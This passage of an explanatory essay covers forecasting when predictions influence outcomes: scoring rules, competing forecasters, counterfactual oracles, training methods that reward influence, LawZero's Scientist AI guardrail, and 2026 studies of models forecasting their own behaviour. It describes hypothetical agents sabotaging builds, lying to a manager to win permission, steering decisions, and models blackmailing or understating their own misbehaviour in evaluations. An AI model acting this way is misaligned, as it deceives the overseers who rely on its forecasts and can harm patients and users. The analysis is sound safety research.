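The drawback is that the penalty for the same small error varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 50, it is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on this score could become accurate for some probabilities and inaccurate for others. A human expert paid by this score might earn millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same problem, and that it gets exponentially worse as the required accuracy increases.

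With more than two outcomes, such as early, on time and late, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. The proof uses a case where shifting the report in one direction moves the true probabilities in another, and the forecaster gains more from that movement than it loses by misreporting. When the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the unavoidable error is roughly proportional to that influence.

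Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers audits as well as scores. The forecaster pays an expected fine that grows with the distance between its report and the true probability before publication. The release fits one of Chan's models, in which the true probability moves part of the way from its starting value towards the report. Here it starts at 0.4 and moves halfway. If the expected fine is (C/2)(p − 0.4)², where C measures how severe the audits are, then the best report under the Brier score is

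p = 0.4 − 0.1/C

for any C of at least 0.25. It is 0.3 when C is 1 and 0.39 when C is 10. Heavier fines bring the report closer to 0.4, but it never gets there.

Chan proposes giving the forecaster a flat payment, minus a penalty for any failed audit, instead of scoring it on the outcome. Its best report is then exactly 0.4. But the auditors must already have a good idea of the true probability, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

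The audit can also require the wrong number. In another of Chan's models, confident forecasts push the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. If a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning and the forecaster publishes that figure, the chance falls to about 0.64. The forecaster passes the audit with 0.9, but anyone who relies on that figure will be misled.

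### Asking about each possible response

A forecaster can instead give the event's probability under each response people might make. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without this care and a 20 per cent chance with it. No single forecast is correct for these patients, because a forecast of 70 per cent or less leaves their risk at 90 per cent and a higher one cuts it to 20 per cent. Forecasting exactly 70 per cent gets the best Brier score, but it also means they don't get the extra care.

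A pair of conditional forecasts, 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, is correct whatever the unit decides. Boeken and colleagues show that if we know which things affect which, but not how, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. This condition would fail if nurses were also less attentive to a patient after seeing a hopeless forecast.

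Vague options cause a similar problem. In one of Hudson's examples, a diner asks a forecaster how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. The forecaster can then influence what the diner orders. If it predicts that they won't enjoy the meal, they may choose something cheap.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may score better by lying. Suppose it tells the intensive care unit that patients die 90 per cent of the time without extra care and 95 per cent of the time with it. The unit withholds the care. The forecaster's accurate 90 per cent forecast scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 it would have scored if honest forecasts had led the unit to give the care. Nobody finds out that the 95 per cent was false, because no patient gets the extra care.

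Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a single forecaster advises a decision-maker who always chooses the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can ensure that the decision-maker chooses the option that is actually best. In their example, one option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The forecaster gets a better score by claiming that the first succeeds only a fifth of the time, because the decision-maker then chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to forecast.

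The forecaster has this motive only when the better option is harder to forecast. Repairing the software build raises its chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.95, so the better option is also more predictable, and an honest forecaster gets a better score.

Boeken and colleagues prove more broadly that when the designer doesn't know how the forecast will affect the decision, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in every case, even about the option the decision-maker takes. This is because some decision-makers might choose the easily forecast option only when the forecaster misreports that option too.

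### Randomising, paying for results and repeating the test

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision-maker should choose partly at random and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option taken. If the intensive care unit gives the extra care with probability r, the forecaster's expected score is

r × (score with care)/r + (1 − r) × (score without care)/(1 − r).

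The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two scores. The forecaster no longer gains by influencing the decision, so it should report both forecasts honestly. But the unit must sometimes withhold care that it knows would save a life, and it must know r. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested in 2020 that the decision-maker could pay the forecaster according to how good the result is. The forecaster then wants the best option chosen, but it can still misstate the probabilities as long as they lead to that choice. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for accuracy, which must be smaller than the difference in value between any two options. For example, if survival is worth 1 and death 0, and extra care is worth 0.8 on average and no care 0.1, then a bonus below 0.7 can't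 make it worthwhile for the forecaster to let the patient go untreated.

This requires the decision-maker to put a value on every outcome, know the smallest difference between options, and act on the forecasts. The response must also account for every route from forecast to outcome. A more basic objection is that an agent with tools is no longer a disinterested forecaster, because it now has a stake in what happens. If it is paid when a patient survives, it has a reason to intervene in the patient's care by any means available, though that may be welcome in a hospital.

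Boeken and colleagues' other proposal is to leave the event's uncertainty out of the score, so that only the penalty for misreporting remains. In the release example, that penalty is (f(p) − p)². A report of 0 would receive a penalty of 0.04, the honest report would receive none, and making the outcome more predictable would not improve the score.

The difficulty is that f(p) is unknown, so the scorer has to estimate it from repeated cases. If the same forecast p applies to n independent cases and the event happens in a share s of them, an unbiased estimate of the penalty is

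(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose the forecast is 0.4 and the event happens in 5 of 10 cases. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.25/9, or about −0.018. An individual estimate can be negative, but the estimates average zero when the forecast equals the event's true probability.

This method needs at least two comparable cases for each response, so it can't score a forecast of a single election. It also requires that some forecast is correct for the responses people actually make. In the intensive care example, it gives the forecaster no reason to lie about the extra care. But if nobody receives that care, it also gives no reason to tell the truth, because the honest pair of forecasts and the false pair both have a penalty of zero.

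### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method uses two or more forecasters. Each gets its own score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. If s is an ordinary proper score for which higher is better, forecaster i receives

s(i) − [sum of s(j) over the other forecasters]/(n − 1).

The decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best. A forecaster then has no special reason to favour an option that is easy to forecast, because that option helps the other forecasters just as much.

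Suppose two forecasters both tell the intensive care unit that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care. The unit withholds the care, and each forecaster gets zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the unit provides the care. The honest forecaster then has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the other about 0.72, so the honest one wins by 0.56. Making a bad option look good doesn't work either, because a forecaster who claims that only 10 per cent die without the care can get it withheld but then loses heavily to a rival who said 90 per cent.

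Hudson proves that in any equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone), the decision-maker takes the best option and every forecaster reports honestly on that option. Any symmetric rule that achieves this must have the zero-sum form, which suggests the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The decision-maker can search a long list of options efficiently by repeatedly asking the forecasters to compare one half with the other.

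Forecasts about the options not taken can still be somewhat wrong. If the decision-maker randomises a little among acceptable options, the forecasters have a reason to be honest about all of them, and the decision-maker never has to risk a catastrophic one. Hudson also considers choosing whichever option the forecasters disagree about. In theory this makes the forecasters honest about every option, but even slight forecast errors make the choice practically random.

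The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium. The first assumption is especially important for agents with tools. If one forecaster secretly broke a build, it would know something its rivals didn't and could win by forecasting the failure. Competition removes the advantage of making an outcome easier for everyone to forecast, but a forecaster can still gain from making it easier for itself alone.

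Hudson tested the method on small simulated decision problems with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became very accurate at predicting the outcomes of the actions the decision-maker chose, because they steered it towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their accuracy across all actions rose early on and then fell sharply, and the decisions stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved, as did the decisions.

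In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than taking away the reward for it. This is encouraging because competition helped even though the versions sometimes disagreed, and so didn't meet the assumption of perfect knowledge. But Hudson deliberately built the incentive to manipulate into the training, and the problems were far simpler than those a language model faces.

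### Choosing among honest forecasts

Sometimes several forecasts would be honest. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper publishes any of these, it will be correct.

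Palacio-Vera treats bank runs as a typical case of people acting as "trackers", who do whatever they expect others to do. If trackers fully believe a public forecast, it can be correct even when the forecaster couldn't have made a correct one in private, because the announcement determines what everyone expects and therefore what they do.

The Brier score gives forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 the same score, 0.09, although at 0.1 the bank will probably survive and at 0.9 it will probably fail. If dishonest reports are allowed, the best report is 1, which makes a run about 95 per cent likely and scores 0.054. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a yes-or-no question has several fixed points, a strictly proper score always favours the lowest or the highest one. The exponential rule above, applied to the probability of a run, would favour 0.9.

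Scoring only the misreporting penalty would remove this preference, since the penalty is zero at all three fixed points, but it would not determine which one the forecaster reports. Suppose the forecaster repeatedly revises its forecast to match the probability that the forecast would produce. It will end up at 0.1 if it starts at 0.55 and at 0.9 if it starts at 0.65, so a small difference in the first guess determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

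An agent that publishes 0.1 because it wants the bank to survive has told the truth, but it has also used the forecast to control the outcome. To forecast without controlling the outcome, it could tell someone responsible for the bank, such as a regulator, that several forecasts would be correct and what each would lead to, then let them choose. The agent would have to do this privately, because depositors who read that a forecast of 0.9 would also be correct might start withdrawing their money.

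## Training for accuracy without rewarding influence

A scoring rule determines which report would score best, but a model doesn't automatically learn to give that report. A gloomy forecast may score better because it leads managers to delay a release, but a model will learn to make gloomy forecasts only if this effect can affect its training. That depends on where the outcomes come from and how developers choose which versions of the model to keep.

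### Questions that have already resolved

Suppose a developer trains the build agent on last year's logs. The model reads what people knew one evening, forecasts whether that night's build passed, and receives a Brier score. Its forecasts can't change results already in the log, so training can improve its score only by teaching it to tell good builds from bad ones.

Now suppose the developer asks the agent to forecast whether tonight's build will fail, leaves it with access to the code, and updates the agent in the morning according to its score. If the agent happened to break the build and forecast a failure, a training method that reinforces everything it did before a good score will reinforce breaking the build along with the forecast.

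Developers generally train language-model forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. They give the model only information from before the answer came out, then score its forecasts. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several chains of thought for the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward depends only on the forecast and on an answer that already exists, although people tend to associate reinforcement learning with agents that pursue outcomes. A common flaw is leakage, where a search result from after the event reveals the answer. Leakage makes a model look better than it is, but it doesn't reward the model for influencing the outcome.

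However, most of these forecasters start as general-purpose models, which developers have often already trained to complete tasks with tools. Training on resolved questions adds no new reward for influence, but it may not undo what the models learned earlier.

### An incentive that only some training methods exploit

A news site that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by understanding its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran an early experiment on which training methods teach a model to improve its accuracy in the second way. They call an incentive "present" if influencing the data would improve the score, and "hidden" if the learner still wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and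 training.

They built two tiny environments to test for this. In one, a model repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so the best honest forecast for both is 0. But whenever its forecast for the first number is above 0.5, the second number will be 0 at the next step. The more often the model makes such forecasts, the worse it fails the test. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest forecasts have an expected squared error of 2 per step. A model that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second has an expected squared error of about 1.25 on the first and none on the second.

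In the other test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but over many rounds a program that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the programs to maximise only the current reward, so they wanted them to defect and counted a program as failing if it mostly cooperated. Cooperating in this test means giving up reward now to improve the situation the program will face next, even though it sounds like the better conduct.

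Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. In the forecasting test, it adjusts each forecast to reduce the current error and treats the numbers as given. It never connects a small error on one number with an earlier forecast of the other.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The measure of success hadn't changed, and each model still learned only from the current step. But a model that had just made its own task easier scored well in the next comparison, so the method copied it. Models often failed both tests when the population was large, and they failed more often when comparisons were more frequent.

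Population-based training could expose the incentive even when it compared the models after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the method also exploits a correlation, since a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and is receiving the reward for that. They tested this without a population, using Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action. If cooperation and defection were equally common on the previous move, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a program that usually repeats its previous move mostly receives 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Rewarding only immediate results is therefore not enough to stop a learner from influencing its own future.

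The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any influence the model had benefits another model instead. This reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten models compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers one type of article always increased their interest in it, and readers became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training helped the recommender reach higher accuracy, and reach it sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. A more accurate recommender might affect its readers more anyway, so the researchers compared models at the same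 level of accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, the models from population-based training changed their readers more than the other models did, but at low accuracy they changed them less. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

The simulated readers would have changed under any recommender, and all these models were far simpler than a language model. But the experiment shows that a safe result can depend on a training detail that people don't usually consider a safety measure. A company is effectively running population-based training by hand if it deploys several forecasters, keeps the one with the best record and builds the next version from it.

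### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Writers on AI safety forums have argued about whether a much more powerful predictor would learn to steer events. *Partial Agency* (abramdemski, 2019), a series of posts, includes a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that predicts whatever people ask it to. Readers disagreed about whether training it for accuracy would lead it to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

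*Predictors as Agents*, another forum post, argues that it would. Suppose an AI laboratory trains a model to predict what a camera there will record, and the staff consult its predictions. A suspicious employee, Bob, asks what his colleague Alice will do. If the model predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Either prediction would be correct, and the post argues that the model would choose the one that made the future easier to predict.

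The post's author later concluded that this was wrong. Suppose the model predicts a quarrel 70 per cent of the time and a reconciliation 30 per cent of the time, and whichever it predicts comes true. The predicted frequencies then match the actual ones, so training has nothing to correct, even if reconciliations are easier to predict in detail. The author now expects such a model to favour whichever self-fulfilling predictions are simplest to learn.

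That correction works only if both predictions are equally self-fulfilling. Suppose instead that a predicted reconciliation always happens, but a predicted quarrel happens 99 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in a reconciliation. If a model predicts a quarrel 70 per cent of the time, quarrels happen 69.3 per cent of the time. If it then adjusts its predictions to match that rate, quarrels become slightly rarer again. After 100 such rounds it predicts a quarrel only about 26 per cent of the time, and eventually it almost never does. The model drifts towards the most self-fulfilling prediction even though the training never rewards influence, because its own forecasts keep changing the data it learns from.

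Participants also disagreed about whether it would help to build a predictor that doesn't know it exists. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes how such a predictor could still go wrong. In its example, a predictor drafts a story about the future and revises it until it seems plausible. The story includes an official who makes a major decision after consulting a second predictor, which has always been right. Any draft in which the second predictor is wrong looks implausible, so the first keeps revising until the second's forecast causes the events it describes. In discussion, the author conceded that this wouldn't happen with every method of revision.

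A self-fulfilling forecast may also have little to do with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but, before handing it over, asks the charity to predict the amount and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only correct prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. The more realistic worry is that ordinary forecasts influence people a little, so a model rewarded when its forecasts come true could learn to manipulate people in small steps.

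*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* recommends asking for a no-action forecast that also assumes everyone ignores the prediction. In the donor example, that forecast would be £1,000,000. Someone considering an action can then ask for forecasts conditional on that action.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Some participants thought the whole problem could be avoided by carefully choosing which outcomes count towards training. Training rewards self-fulfilling forecasts if people read a forecast and act on it before the model receives its score, but not if nobody reads the forecast until the event has resolved.

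In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke turned this idea into a design they called a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A random draw decides whether anyone will see each answer. Only the unseen answers are later scored against what happened. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

In the intensive care example, patients don't get the extra care if nobody reads the forecast, so the oracle should put their chance of dying at 90 per cent. When the staff see that answer, they provide the care and most of these patients survive. The forecast is useful because it describes what would happen if nobody read it. But a relative who asked whether the patient would live would need the 20 per cent figure.

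The design has practical drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it learns from only 1 per cent of its answers, and the people who asked those questions get no answer. In intensive care, some patients would have to go without a forecast that could save them.

Hiding an agent's answer doesn't stop it from using tools to make that answer come true, just as a footballer who seals a prediction in an envelope can still throw the game. The developer would also have to switch off the tools until the event resolved, or choose events the agent couldn't affect.

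Others replied that a sufficiently capable model could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist even if training never rewarded one. But knowing this wouldn't by itself give the model a reason to make them. Sealed questions can't show what a model would do if it had influence. A model that simply reports what the evidence supports and one that is trying to be proved right would give the same sealed forecasts and get the same scores. They would behave differently only after deployment, when the second model could influence the outcome. *Partial Agency* makes a similar point about a goal-seeking process that might arise inside a trained model. The process could respond short-sightedly throughout training while having longer-term goals. Since sealed questions don't favour such a model over the honest one either, the possibility is a reason to test for such a model but not to expect one.

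### Recording claims instead of believing them

LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, applies the same idea to every stage of training. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build it from an existing language model. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* explains their concern that language models learn to imitate people who write in pursuit of goals, and that reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency by rewarding results.

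To prevent this imitation, software would first convert all the training text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven theorems become statements of fact. Everything else becomes a record that a certain source said it at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The society did say this, so the Predictor can learn from the record without accepting the claim.

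During training, the Predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to teach it about the world and not just about what people say, because one fact can explain why many unconnected sources agree, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. If it holds, users could ask whether a claim is true without getting an imitation of how people usually answer. An agent's note that "the build will fail tonight" would enter the data as something an agent wrote, and the Predictor would infer both whether the build will fail and why the agent wrote the note.

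The ideal answer to any question is the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n),

where P_0 is a broad set of starting probabilities over possible causal explanations of the world and D_n is a fixed collection of n records. Training minimises a measure J of how far the Predictor's answers are from this ideal, and J is zero only if they all match it. In this framework an honest answer can still be wrong, because the records may be incomplete or misleading.

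### What consequence-invariant training rules out

Consequence-invariant training requires that the measure J, the rule for updating the model and the choice of which version to keep never favour a Predictor because of what its answers would cause, whether developers have observed those effects or only predicted them. Population-based training on live outcomes would violate this requirement, as would picking the version with the lowest error after deployment.

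To forecast the effects of its own answers, the Predictor must learn to estimate how probable an event would be if its answer were set to q. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe asking this for different values of q, including ones the Predictor wouldn't give. They acknowledge that ensuring the replies are accurate is still an open problem. When training involves these predicted effects, it must not use them to correct the answer that caused them.

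Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which is based on symmetry. Imagine relabelling future events in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If σ is a relabelling of this kind, and σQ is the Predictor Q with its answers relabelled to match, then training must satisfy

J(σQ) = J(Q),

and its updates must treat Q and σQ alike. A training process that preferred heads to tails would fail this requirement.

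One of their examples is a counter that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor publishes a probability of "up" anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so the Predictor could steer the counter by choosing among them. But if its forecasts are mirror-symmetric between up and down, favouring "up" at 3 means favouring "down" equally at −3, so it can't push the counter towards 5 from every position.

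It could still push the counter towards 0, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out favouring one of two matching outcomes, but not all steering. A bank's survival and its collapse aren't obviously mirror images, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how much protection the definition gives when there are few symmetries. They require the symmetry only of the training process, not of each Predictor it produces, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

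### A guardrail on each answer

An accurate answer can still be dangerous, so software checks it before releasing it. The software asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise. It withholds the answer if

logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(withhold)) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)] and α is a threshold set by the designers.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55 per cent chance of working, and estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be, say, 1 per cent, the difference in log-odds is about 3.7. With a threshold of 1, the user would get no prediction.

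The guardrail is designed to take consequences into account. When several forecasts would each be correct once published, the software may also pick the one that leads to less harm. This controls outcomes, but people choose the criteria openly and others can inspect them. The method assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is often false in a hospital. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

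### The safety bound

A faulty Predictor could get harmful answers past the guardrail by underestimating their risks. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, as judged by the ideal posterior. They then group all possible Predictors into bands according to J, so that the members of a band are about equally far from the ideal. Their main theorem is

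P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the model's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

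The argument that R is small assumes that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users would take 100 damaging replies to each. The guardrail would then have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of making every one would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

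The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. Neural networks generalise, so one misunderstanding can cause thousands of similar errors. If a Predictor failed to recognise slow emotional manipulation, it might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If the chance of that misunderstanding were 1 per cent, the chance of the whole disaster would be 1 per cent too. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also note that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors have little effect on J. The theorem therefore doesn't answer the hardest question, which is how rare dangerous Predictors are.

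The same is true of C. Training changes a random network enormously, and it could multiply a tiny share by enough to make it large. Consequence-invariance is a reason to think it won't, because no training signal favours harm, but dangerous Predictors could still share some feature that training favours for other reasons. In practice, nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that a proposed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

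The safety case also needs the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. If the records contain little about a new kind of hazard, even a perfect Predictor may underestimate it. Many answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk could also add up to an unacceptable total. Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that doesn't depend on the claim about C. If the ideal is safe, a Predictor becomes safe as its answers approach the ideal. The result doesn't cover how dangerous the Predictor might be along the way.

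### From the proposal to a working system

Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that converts text into records must achieve, but they don't give a complete algorithm. Converting most of the internet would probably take something like a language model, whose classifications would determine what the Predictor treats as fact. If it misclassified an engineer's confident comment as a test result, the Predictor would learn the comment as fact. To limit such errors, Bengio and colleagues propose treating a record as somebody's claim unless there is clear reason not to. Their paper is theoretical, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is building the system gradually and testing the components at increasing scale.

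The guarantee covers a single training run on fixed data, but a real system would have successors. Bengio and colleagues allow observations made after deployment to enter the data for a later run as ordinary records. The quarrels and reconciliations are an example of what could follow, since each Predictor would learn from a world that the previous one's forecasts had changed. Recording which forecasts people had read would help the next Predictor account for their effects.

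Even if every run followed the rule, customers might also bring selection back by continuing to buy the Predictors with the best live records. Over several generations, this would favour any design that made its forecasts come true. Developers could reduce the problem by borrowing an idea from context swapping and judging each Predictor only on events that people had forecast with a different Predictor.

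A disinterested Predictor can also be part of an agent that pursues particular outcomes. Suppose a planning program has the goal of getting the build to pass, and it uses the Predictor to estimate the results of several actions. One action is to tell the manager, falsely, that the release will fail without more access to the code. The Predictor may accurately estimate that this lie is the most likely to get the build to pass, and the program will then lie to the manager. The guardrail would stop this only if its designers had included such deception among the harms it checks for. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work, although they want the agents' goals to be explicit in code that people can audit.

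### One model that must forecast and act

Most agents in use today are single models that both forecast and act. They can't follow the whole scheme, because learning to act generally means learning from results. LawZero cites a 2024 paper in which Margaret Li and colleagues described how the reinforcement learning that makes a language model behave as a coherent agent also makes it worse at predicting the full range of human text. Fornasiere and colleagues want to separate forecasting from acting for a related reason. In their design, one component can propose ideas freely as long as a neutral one judges them.

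A developer who needs a single model can still use much of the method. The build agent could practise forecasting on past builds, or on tonight's build with its tools switched off. On nights when it can edit the code, the developer could reward it for doing its assigned work and leave its forecast unscored, so that sabotaging the build would not increase its reward. To train action-conditional forecasts, the developer could have somebody other than the agent decide whether it makes the repair, by tossing a coin if necessary, and then score the forecast for that action. Krueger's experiment suggests also using resolved questions, rather than live records, to choose between versions of the model.

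These steps remove the reward for changing an outcome to improve a forecasting score, but the agent's other work can give it a different reason to misreport. Suppose the developer rewards the agent whenever the build passes, and the manager authorises the repair only if the forecast chance of a pass without it is below 0.5. The honest forecast is 0.6, so the manager would leave the build alone. If the agent reports 0.4 instead, it gets permission for the repair, which raises the chance of a pass to 0.95. Leaving live forecasts unscored doesn't discourage this lie, and practice on past builds helps only if the honesty it teaches carries over to live forecasts. The manager would do better to get the forecast from a separate model that isn't rewarded when the build passes.

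## How well language models forecast their own behaviour

A separate forecaster would still need to know how the agent is likely to behave. If the agent makes the repair with probability r, the build's overall chance of passing is

0.6 + 0.35r,

which is 0.775 when r is one half. An agent that makes half the repairs but believes it makes all of them would report 0.95. The obvious way to find r is to ask the agent, and several studies from 2026 measure how far one can trust the answer. They ask models about their usual behaviour or their next response, so they mostly avoid the dispute over whether an agent can forecast a choice it is still making.

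### Asking a model about itself

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what the models did in nine evaluations. One evaluation tests sycophancy. After the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, a user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers record how often the model gives up its correct answer. They measure this separately for each school or university subject, so a model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict the subjects in which it gives way most often.

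The other evaluations cover general knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools under pressure, and choosing answers the model believes are wrong in order to earn more points. Two more measure how often an airline's customer-service agent breaks company policy and how often it passes customers to a human. The last uses fictional scenarios in which the model can blackmail someone, leak secrets, or let a person die.

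The twelve model entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set to low. Blandfort and Pawar tried fifteen ways of predicting the behaviour and scored each by how well its predictions correlated with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they don't track it at all. The table gives averages for the main methods.

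| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the same description but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown those same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
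| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Models predict their own behaviour better with more information, but the same information would help any other predictor too. Asking about AI agents in general scored 0.28, and asking about "you" scored 0.24. That gap is small enough to be chance, so we can't conclude that the general question works better. But if the models had useful knowledge of themselves, asking about "you" should have worked clearly better, and it didn't. When models predicted from the exact questions, their predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27).

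The 0.53 reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because it requires test results from other models on the same questions and is high mainly where all models behave alike. The correlation is 0.89 for choosing wrong answers to earn points but −0.09 for breaking the airline's policy, where Blandfort and Pawar estimate that nearly all the measurable variation is particular to each model. Self-knowledge would be most useful in a case like this, yet models shown the exact tasks reached only 0.11. This is weak evidence on its own, because each model had only seven airline conditions to predict and saw only the start of a long conversation.

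The models may have a little self-knowledge. Their predictions from the exact questions still correlated with their behaviour at 0.12 after the researchers adjusted for what other models did, but careful reading of the questions could also explain this. The study did not detect that larger models described themselves any better than smaller ones, though it can't rule out a modest improvement.

### "I would not" as an answer

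Naming the model as the subject clearly made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. When they could see the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate to be higher.

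This is partly because the models answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. When the question was about "you", 72 per cent of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent when it was about a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar read the answers that changed most between the two wordings and found that "would you" drew statements of policy, such as "I would not", while the generic wording drew estimates of frequency. In Clark's terms, the models gave directive answers when the researchers wanted receptive ones, which badly misleads anyone who needs to know how often the model misbehaves.

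Explaining the test more fully could make a model's forecast of its own behaviour worse. One of Google's small Gemini models at first predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75 per cent of the time. After the researchers spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

Asking models about AI agents in general, rather than about themselves, removes much of the self-flattery but doesn't reliably produce accurate estimates. In the blackmail scenarios, models understated the behaviour by 33 points when describing themselves and by 17 points when describing AI agents in general. In the test with points for wrong answers, they understated it by only 2 points when describing themselves but overstated it by 31 points when describing AI agents in general.

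### Evidence for some self-knowledge

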